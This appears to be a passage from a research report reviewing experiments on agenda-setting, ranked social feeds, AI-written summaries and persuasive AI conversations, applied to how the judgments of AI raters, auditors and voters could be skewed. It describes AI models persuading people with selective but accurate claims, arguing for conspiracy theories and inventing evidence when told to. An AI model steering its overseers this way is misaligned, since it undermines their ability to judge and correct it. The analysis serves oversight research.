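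Priming occurs when the salience of an issue affects how people judge something else. People who evaluate a president or a chatbot combine their views on several aspects of performance, and they give more weight to the aspects that come to mind most easily. Suppose a rater gives a chatbot 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. If helpfulness counts for 70% of the overall score and safety for 30%, the score is 7.5. If a week of stories about accidents raises the weight of safety to 60%, the score falls to 6.0, although the rater's opinion of the chatbot's helpfulness and safety hasn't changed.

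The newscast experiments found signs of this in ratings of President Carter. In the second experiment, viewers' overall ratings of Carter correlated at 0.88 with their ratings of his record on defence if they had seen the defence stories, and at 0.53 if they had not. The pattern was similar for pollution and inflation. In the first experiment, overall ratings followed the same pattern, but ratings of Carter's competence showed the opposite one. In follow-up experiments, Iyengar and colleagues found that priming was stronger when the news presented the president as responsible for the problem. By analogy, a story that blames a developer for an accident might affect ratings of its chatbot more than a story that blames the user.

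Political knowledge offers some protection against the influence of news coverage. In the second experiment, participants who mentally argued with the stories changed their ratings less (a correlation of −0.40). One viewer of a toxic waste story, for instance, objected that the reporter had no evidence of a link to lung disease. Participants who knew most about politics argued most.

### How quickly salience fades

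Iyengar and colleagues gave their final questionnaire a full day after the last broadcast, so the effect lasted at least that long. They did not measure it again. King and colleagues followed the response for longer. About a third of the extra posts appeared on the first day, and by the sixth day the daily effect was close to zero.

Posting about an issue may fade faster than its salience. People often stop discussing a subject because they have said what they wanted to, and may still think of it when someone asks. Geiß gave older stories less weight, down to almost nothing after two weeks, but this was an assumption of the analysis, not a finding. The evidence indicates that public discussion fades over days, but it doesn't establish how long an issue stays prominent in a person's mind.

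Even if the effect fades quickly, continued coverage can renew it. The evening news did so every day, and a feed can do so every few minutes. A paid rater who reads the feed at lunch would rate answers that afternoon while the effect was fresh. An auditor who spends two months on a system might lose the effect of any one story, but not of a subject that the feed keeps bringing back.

### What an overseer thinks to look for

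Much of an overseer's work is deciding which failures to look for. The studies cited here tested voters and television viewers, not people who oversee AI, so what follows about overseers is an inference.

Suppose an auditor has a week to examine a chatbot, which is enough time for three detailed tests. The chatbot sometimes recommends unsafe doses of medicine for children. The auditor's feed has been full of stories about copyright and political bias, with none about medical advice. The auditor would agree, if asked, that chatbots can give unsafe medical advice, but nobody asks. The auditor tests for problems with copyright, political bias and privacy, and reports no serious fault.

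Suppose that 60% of auditors would think to test medical advice after reading a chronological feed that covered the subject, but only 40% would after reading a ranked feed that left it out. If the test finds the fault 90% of the time, 54% of audits uncover it with the chronological feed and 36% with the ranked feed. The omission lowers the detection rate by 18 percentage points without giving any auditor a false belief or changing what they would say about medical advice if asked.

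The newscast experiments support only part of this account. Both removed defence stories from some participants' news, and defence kept its rank among those viewers. *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder's later book on their experiments, reports that issues the national news ignores lose credibility, but a few days without coverage may not make people rank an issue lower if they already have it in mind. If so, omission would mainly prevent an issue from gaining the importance that coverage would have given it. That would still count as contamination when the comparison diet includes the coverage, and it would matter most for new kinds of failure, which auditors do not already have in mind.

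Auditors also know far more about AI than the average television viewer knows about defence, and many work from fixed lists of tests. Both should reduce the effect. But in the experiments, knowledge protected viewers because they argued with the stories, and auditors cannot argue with material the AI never shows them. A fixed list helps only with the failures its writers thought to include.

The effect may be larger for voters. Weaver and colleagues conclude that agenda-setting is strongest for issues that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy. Many AI failures are also outside most people's direct experience. A voter can notice a chatbot's clumsy answer, but is unlikely to learn from daily life that a model helped someone break into a hospital's computers. If the feed leaves that out, the voter may never ask a candidate about it.

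## Field experiments with television news and ranked feeds

The newscast experiments changed what people watched on four evenings in a university town. Researchers have since changed what people see at home for weeks or months, by paying television viewers to watch another channel and by altering which posts appear in social media feeds. These trials are the closest match to the rater's week on X, because participants see real material in their daily lives. But the researchers asked participants about politics, not AI systems.

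### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In autumn 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN. They published the results in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The participants seemed unlikely to be persuaded. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week and less than half an hour of CNN a month, and 92% called themselves Republicans.

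Broockman and Kalla described the design in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find suitable households, then asked people to pick up to seven prime-time hours when they would be willing to watch CNN. Among those who agreed, they randomly chose households to receive $15 an hour for four weeks, while the control group received nothing. To check that people were watching, the researchers sent surprise quizzes about the programmes and paid only for correct answers. Participants answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly. The trial included 763 people, 304 of them in the paid group. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

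Three days after the payments stopped, the paid viewers considered the issues Fox had emphasised less important than the control group did. For example, they rated COVID-19 as more important than the negative consequences of racial protests. They were also less likely to believe that the Trump campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies, or that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. They rated Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale of warmth that usually runs from 0 to 100. The trial had no detectable effect on how they voted.

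Most of these shifts were modest. In *Classification testing*, Eggers and Li (2026) reanalysed the trial's 32 preregistered indices, each combining answers on one theme. Sixteen showed a statistically significant effect, when chance alone would produce one or two. These included the importance of issues, perceptions of events, and policy preferences on subjects the networks had covered. The result for policy preferences on subjects the networks had not covered was inconclusive.

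Eggers and Li also classified the effects by size, using 0.15 SD as the threshold for a substantial effect. Only two indices clearly passed it, both from the quiz surveys: perceptions of current events, and how favourable those perceptions were to each party. Twelve were clearly below it, including racial prejudice and support for democratic norms. The effect on issue importance had a clear direction, but it is uncertain whether it reached 0.15 SD.

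### Partisan coverage filtering

Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports or omits an event depending on whether it helps the network's side. During the trial, Fox said far less than CNN about Trump's failures in handling the pandemic. The agreements that normalised Israel's relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which counted as a success for Trump, got far less coverage on CNN than on Fox. A viewer of either channel could form a skewed picture even if every report was accurate.

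Filtering would work the same way on news about AI. Suppose a chatbot has ten notable successes and ten notable failures in a month, and a feed shows eight of the successes and two of the failures. A reader who takes the feed as a fair sample will think that 80% of the news about the chatbot is good, when the true figure is 50%. Someone who knew that the feed showed 80% of successes and 20% of failures could recover the true counts, since 8 / 0.8 and 2 / 0.2 both equal ten. But nobody can work out those rates from the feed alone, because it doesn't show how many stories were left out.

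Watching CNN taught the participants something about Fox's coverage rates. They disagreed more strongly, by 0.20 SD, with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. But their opinion of CNN didn't improve, and learning this about Fox didn't keep them from watching it. Lempinen reports that by a second survey two months later, they had gone back almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions.

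So almost none of the shift remained after two months. It is unclear how quickly it faded, because the researchers took no measurements in between and a presidential election with very heavy news coverage took place during that time.

The trial also bears on whether leaving an issue out of the news makes it seem less important. In the newscast experiments, viewers who saw no defence stories for a few days ranked defence as highly as before. In this trial, after four weeks of watching more CNN, the paid viewers gave Fox's favoured issues less importance than the control group did. But they also saw CNN's treatment of some of those issues, so omission may not explain the difference.

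In the terms used for overseers, the trial measures contamination from watching mostly Fox, compared with watching some CNN. Broockman and Kalla do not treat CNN as the neutral baseline. In a passage from their 2022 draft quoted by Truth or Fiction, they say they would have had CNN viewers switch to Fox if a Democrat had been president.

### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

Unlike a television channel, a ranked feed can affect what people see after they stop using it, because they keep following accounts they found there. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effect of X's feed in 2023 without the company's involvement. X let users choose between the ranked For You tab and the Following tab, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company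 YouGov, randomly assigned each to one tab, and paid them to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the trial, 76% of these people used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the random assignment created two experiments. About half of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. Of the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 did not switch. The table gives the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations (SD). On the political measures, a positive figure means a more conservative position.

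| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

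Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. About 25% of participants who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The result on policy priorities matters most for oversight because it is close to a measure of salience. When participants ranked policy areas, those who had switched to the algorithmic feed ranked issues such as inflation, immigration and crime higher, but their party loyalties stayed the same. Agenda-setting research would predict this from a change in coverage, although the users may also have changed their minds about the issues.

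The main result comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, under a quarter of the sample. Because this group is small, the estimate for the combined index is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the reported estimate. The effect seems to come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

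The null result for switching off is better supported because three times as many people contributed to it. The reported estimate and its P value imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.04 SD. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the combined index should have fallen by about 0.12 SD, which is well outside that margin.

### What the algorithm left behind

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in the chronological feed and in the algorithmic one. News organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic feed. Political activists accounted for 22% of the chronological feed and 27% of the algorithmic one, and entertainment accounts for 42% and 52%. The feeds differed less in political leaning. When the researchers compared each user's two feeds, conservative posts were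 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 1 point more common.

People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists, which changed their chronological feed as well. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of users who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm with those of users who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the first group. The new follows may help explain how the algorithm changed people's views in seven weeks, since a tilt of 2.9 points seems too slight to do so alone.

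If both figures are right, the accounts people began following added about three times as much conservative material as the algorithm's selection did. Switching to the chronological tab would remove the algorithm's selection but keep those accounts. The 76% who began on the algorithmic feed had presumably built up their lists this way long before the trial, which would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect on them.

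This is a good explanation, but the trial doesn't prove it. The 9-point figure comes from a small group, and its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5. Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have been the direct test. The starting groups also differed, because people on the chronological feed had chosen it and were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits and the asymmetry remained, but people who like to control their own feed may also differ in unmeasured ways.

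The explanation implies that a chronological feed is a flawed baseline for measuring the influence of a ranked one. Suppose a company asks some of its raters to use only the Following tab in the week before a rating session. Their feeds would still be full of posts from accounts that the algorithm once suggested. Their ratings might not differ from those of colleagues who used the For You tab, and the company could wrongly conclude that the ranked feed had never influenced either group.

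### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no change

Before the X trial, the best evidence on ranked feeds came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. In the experiment closest to the X trial, Andy Guess and co-authors gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but there was no detectable change in their political attitudes or polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists similar null results from experiments on the same platforms that removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertising.

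These findings conflict with the X trial only if switching a ranked feed off reverses the effects of switching it on. The Meta experiment tested switching off, and the X trial had the same result when it tested that too. Guess and co-authors' participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment began, so their lists of friends, pages and accounts could already reflect what the algorithm had shown them. The null result is therefore good evidence that a late switch to a chronological feed does little, but poor evidence about the ranked feed's earlier effects on participants.

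Differences between the platforms may matter as well. In 2023 X's algorithm favoured conservative posts for users of both parties, so any effect would tend to push them all in the same direction. A feed that gave each side more of its own material could push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Nobody has yet published an experiment in which Facebook users who have never had a ranked feed start using one, and participants would be hard to find.

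Experiments in which people leave a platform are consistent with the same explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation, and a 2020 study in which it reduced reported support for Trump, though the latter result did not meet its preregistered threshold. Deactivation also changes much else about a person's day, so these studies do not isolate the effect of followed accounts.

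In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) more directly tested the effect of following particular accounts. From August to December 2024, they encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the creators' videos, and this group watched 11 to 15 from each creator. By election time, the group's policy positions were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people the researchers had paid to follow nonpolitical creators.

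Part of that gap came from the comparison group, which had become more conservative even though the researchers had chosen nonpolitical content for it. Chmel and colleagues think the payments led its members to spend more time on social media at a time when right-leaning posts were doing well there.

Creators who mostly avoided politics changed viewers' policy views about as much as creators who discussed it constantly, and viewers trusted the less political creators more. By analogy, a rater could pick up an opinion of an AI company from a cooking or gaming channel that mentions it twice a year. A search of the rater's feed for AI news would probably miss those mentions.

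The effect also lasted longer than CNN's effect on Fox viewers. In January the participants still gave a larger share of donations to liberal causes, by about 10 percentage points, although their shift in attitudes had weakened. They had also kept watching the creators after the payments stopped, whereas the Fox viewers had stopped watching CNN. Two trials with different people and different outcomes can't settle the matter, but the pattern suggests that a shift lasts about as long as the viewing that produced it. How quickly an effect fades after exposure ends may therefore matter less for a feed that someone opens every day than for a single programme.

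### Experiments that re-rank the posts

X's two tabs offer only two feeds, but researchers can create others with a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on screen. Piccardi and co-authors used one on X to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, ten days with fewer such posts near the top reduced polarisation by the equivalent of 2.1 points on a 100-point feeling thermometer.

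Turning on X's own algorithm for seven weeks had no effect on that kind of polarisation. The two results are compatible because X's algorithm changed many things about the feed at once, including the amounts of news and entertainment, whereas Piccardi and co-authors changed only the content most likely to affect how people felt about the other party. A null result for a whole algorithm therefore doesn't show that someone couldn't change an attitude by tuning the feed for that purpose. In the two-period example, the company gained approval by changing only the number of stories about one harm.

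Stray and colleagues tested five re-ranking methods, three of which had won a competition for researchers. Their browser extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025, for 9,386 people. All participants' feeds passed through the same server with the same half-second delay, so that participants could not tell from the page's speed whether their feed had been altered. The main outcome was affective polarisation, which combines the gap in warmth towards the two parties with the gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each.

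| Method | What it did to the feed | Reduction in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
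| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both parties would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | 0.044 SD |

The pooled reduction across all five methods was 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 points on the thermometer. Participants also trusted other people in general slightly more. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. They spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and about 20 more on X.

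An effect of 0.027 SD is very small, and with ten preregistered outcomes, a single result at the 5% level would not be strong evidence by itself. This one is more credible because all five methods gave results in the same direction and Piccardi and co-authors found a similar effect. The figure probably understates what a platform could achieve, since the extension worked only in desktop browsers. If the effect is proportional to exposure, a participant who did half of their scrolling on a phone would show only half of it. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

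The Add News result is puzzling because participants' feelings about the parties changed, but they scored no better on questions about the news, which made up as much as 15% of their feeds. In the Fox trial, perceptions of events changed more than almost anything else. The Fox viewers had an obvious reason to watch closely, because their pay depended on the quizzes. People who scroll past a headline may keep an impression of it but forget the facts, much as the altered newscasts influenced viewers regardless of how much they remembered.

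### What these trials can show about overseers

These experiments improve on laboratory studies because people saw real posts and programmes in their usual surroundings, over weeks or months. Together, the trials are good evidence that committed or experienced people can be influenced by what they are shown, since even Fox viewers with firm opinions and a low regard for CNN changed some of their beliefs.

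It is harder to judge whether overseers' views would shift by similar amounts. Almost every participant already had an opinion of Donald Trump, and settled opinions are hard to shift. Many people know much less about AI companies or the rules that apply to them, so their views on these could shift further. But paid raters have written instructions and auditors have evidence to examine, which should leave less room for general impressions to affect their judgments. None of the trials included such a task. Of the overseers, voters are the most like the participants. For them, the X result on policy priorities is fairly direct evidence that a feed can change which issues get attention, though it doesn't show that AI would be one of those issues.

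The average effect can also differ from the effect on a particular group of overseers. If the X algorithm affected mainly Republicans and Independents, its effect on a pool of raters would depend on how many of the raters belonged to those groups. X has also changed its ranking since 2023, so the direction of that year's effect is weak evidence about the direction of the present one.

Each trial also changed what scattered individuals watched or read while everyone around them carried on as before. A feed that reaches a whole population has further effects, because people repeat what they read and creators adjust their posts to suit the ranking. Suppose a ranked feed raises each user's concern about an issue by 3 points directly, and raises everyone's by another 2 points through conversation. A trial that takes a few thousand users off the feed will find a difference of only 3 points, because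 those users still talk to their friends. The other 2 points are a correlated error that is especially harmful to oversight, because they affect even overseers who never open the feed and are the same in the treatment and control groups.

The trials cannot measure the effects of earlier exposure for the same reason. Years of watching Fox News had shaped both groups before the CNN trial began, and in the X trial even users of the chronological tab may have used the ranked one before.

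## Survey experiments with AI summaries and AI conversations

A feed or a television channel selects whole posts and reports. An AI summary also selects which points within them to keep, and a chatbot can keep supplying points as long as the user replies. Researchers have mostly studied summaries and chatbots through survey experiments, in which people recruited online read a text or chat with an AI model and answer questions straight afterwards. Participants have little say in what they see, so these experiments measure how a summary or conversation affects people who pay attention to it, but not how often people do so.

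### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About four in five participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results, either at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model, GPT-4o, to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

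Everything in the summary also appeared in the results around it, so the summary changed the page's emphasis but not its information. The comparison is with the same page without the summary. The table shows how far participants moved towards the summary's side.

| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 SD (not significant) | 0.21 SD |
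| View of policy | 0.04 SD (not significant) | 0.23 SD |

Attitudes shifted by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Two groups who read summaries with opposite slants would therefore end up about half a standard deviation apart, even though both were given the same twelve results. Harms-only summaries seem to have moved policy views more than benefits-only ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

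A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, by 0.10 SD for benefits and 0.17 SD for harms. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Moving a summary down the page would protect readers only weakly, since the figures imply that even mid-page summaries shifted attitudes by about 0.3 points.

Benefits-only summaries changed attitudes less among people who were more familiar with the topic. The effect shrank by 0.19 points for each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale, so the attitudes of someone two points more familiar than average would hardly have changed. Harms-only summaries, however, changed attitudes about equally whatever the reader's familiarity. If the same were true of audits, an expert might resist a reassuring summary of a chatbot's record but still choose which risks to examine based on an alarming one. The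 evidence on familiarity is weaker than the main result because Xu and colleagues measured familiarity after participants had seen the page, which could have affected their answers.

People with higher general trust in AI also moved further. Participants trusted the summaries about equally whichever side the summaries took, which suggests that the slant did not put them off.

The setting was artificial. Participants couldn't click on the results and had no reason of their own to search, and half finished the study in under five minutes. The experiment didn't test whether the shift lasted. The researchers also slanted the summaries deliberately, so the experiment shows what one-sided summaries would do, but not that commercial search engines produce them.

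### A summary that nobody asked to persuade

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether factual summaries written by a chatbot can change readers' opinions. They gave 1,912 Americans accounts of two events: a general strike in Seattle in 1919, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which wrote either in its default manner, as "a historian and teacher", or with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All the AI versions were factually accurate.

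Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the default AI summaries, a difference of 0.14 SD. It was 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative version. By this measure, the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, relative to Wikipedia. GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning accounts of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when it was not instructed to write as a historian.

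The overall effect found for the default summaries is uncertain. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they detected no effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect. An overall effect should normally appear in at least one of the groups. The groups may have been too small to reveal a shift of 0.1 points, or the readers of the default version may have included slightly more liberals by chance. The deliberately liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the framing of accurate facts can change opinions, but only suggestive evidence that a model's default framing does.

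Wikipedia is the comparison diet here, and the study doesn't establish whether its account or the AI's is closer to a fair one.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports a series of randomised trials from 2025 with 2,858 people. Conversations with AI strengthened true beliefs and weakened false ones as much as participants' own searches did. This is reassuring about the accuracy of an overseer's beliefs, but not about which facts are salient to them.

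### Conversations with a model that tries to persuade

The largest experiments explicitly told the model to change people's minds. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. They could leave after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

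Across the conditions tested, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, this shift would be nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message moved them by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants 2.9 and 3.6 points more. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, which is relevant to overseers who read AI output without conversing with the AI.

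### Why dense factual claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was less effective than facts, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

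The strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. This comparison involves only eight strategies, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain, but a later experiment using a different method supports it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. After coaching, the human experts could match the AI only when the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length.

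*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were the most likely to change people's minds. However, participants often went against the AI's suggestion in their final decision.

Pushing the models to make more claims made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by a similar amount. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model using every technique they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

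The models do not seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model trying to produce many relevant claims runs out of true ones.

A developer can change how persuasive a model is without changing its size. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another that differed only in the later stages of training, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only 3.2 points of persuasiveness. An auditor who tested how persuasive one version of a chatbot was could not assume that the result held after an update.

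The psychologist Tom Stafford considers these findings good news. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that if people are persuaded by evidence and argument, they are responding to reasons and not to manipulation. He also draws on experiments by Hause Lin and co-authors, whose AI models argued for candidates with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects on voters were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

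Stafford is right that it is sensible to change one's mind after hearing evidence. But the listener hears only the evidence the model chose, and can't check two dozen claims in nine minutes. An overseer who responded reasonably to one-sided evidence would still reach a one-sided conclusion.

### How much of the shift remains

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The initial effect was about 9 points, and 36% to 42% of it (between 3 and 4 points) remained. An auditor who wrote up findings a month after a persuasive conversation would still be partly influenced by it.

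*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for longer. Participants discussed legal markets for kidneys, or free trade, with a chatbot based on the older model GPT-3.5. Most of the changes in attitude were still present after a week. By seven weeks only conversations built on stories still had an effect, though the overall shift was detectable at eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument correctly made no difference. In the newscast experiments, too, how well people remembered the content was a poor predictor of how much it influenced them.

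These effects lasted longer than those of having Fox viewers watch CNN for four weeks, which had almost vanished two months later. The Fox viewers went back to a channel that argued the other side, while few people in Britain would have encountered daily opposition to what a chatbot told them about one of 707 issues. An overseer's change of opinion may likewise last longer on subjects that the rest of their reading rarely covers.

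### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

If facts and evidence are what persuade people, AI might be better at spreading true beliefs than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued either for the theory or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged 91% of them false.

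| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and its normal safeguards made little difference. However, large changes in belief were more common when it argued for the truth. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

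Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against it almost unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it argued against it instead, and belief in the theory fell. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than it was without the instruction to be accurate.

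The last three models and GPT-5.2 had explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, and when the researchers told it to promote a theory, belief in it fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other three models did not resist them.

Some of the misleading effect survived the accuracy instruction because true statements can mislead. A model can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. In each of the three GPT-4o experiments, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A company could therefore check every sentence of an AI-written briefing, find no errors, and still give its auditors a false impression.

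After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction was immediate, specific and addressed to people who had just learned of the deception. Overseers misled by a briefing's emphasis are unlikely to get such a correction, because someone would first have to notice the problem.

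The experiments also measured public statements separately from private belief. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, the increases were all below 9 points and none was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat in public. Raters may therefore show more of the effect than auditors, because an anonymous rating is closer to a private belief than a signed audit report is.

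People who trusted AI more changed their views further in both directions, and people who used it often changed theirs less. Paid raters and laboratory staff use AI constantly, which might make them harder to persuade than the average participant. But participants weren't assigned to use AI often, so some other trait of frequent users could explain why their views changed less.

### Pooled effects

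The AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, collects randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the review's November 2026 release found that AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. That is close to the 0.5 SD that counts as large for a political attitude.

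Costello and colleagues report effects of more than 1 SD, but most of the difference from other studies probably comes from measuring effects in standard deviations. They recruited only people who were unsure about their own theory, so the starting answers had an SD of only about 11 points. A 12-point change is more than 1 SD on that measure, but would be about 0.5 SD if the SD were 25 points. Effects in standard deviations are comparable across studies only when participants' initial opinions varied by about the same amount.

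Pooled results also go out of date quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. According to Tadepalli's summary, AI was on average about as persuasive as people, but the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI wrote a single message or held a conversation. Within a year, AI models were beating expert persuaders. People's scepticism may also be changing. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* describes a meta-analysis of 24 publications in which the more recent studies found that people judged false AI-written text to be more accurate and credible.

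### What forced exposure does to the estimates

A survey experiment delivers the persuasive material to nearly everyone in the treatment group. Outside the experiment, many people would never encounter it. As a first approximation:

average effect on a population = share of people exposed × average effect on those people

Suppose an experiment finds that a persuasive conversation moves people by 9 points, but only 5% of voters would ever have one. Voters would then move by 0.45 points on average. The experiment correctly measured the effect on people who have the conversation, but applying that result to the whole electorate would overestimate the effect twentyfold.

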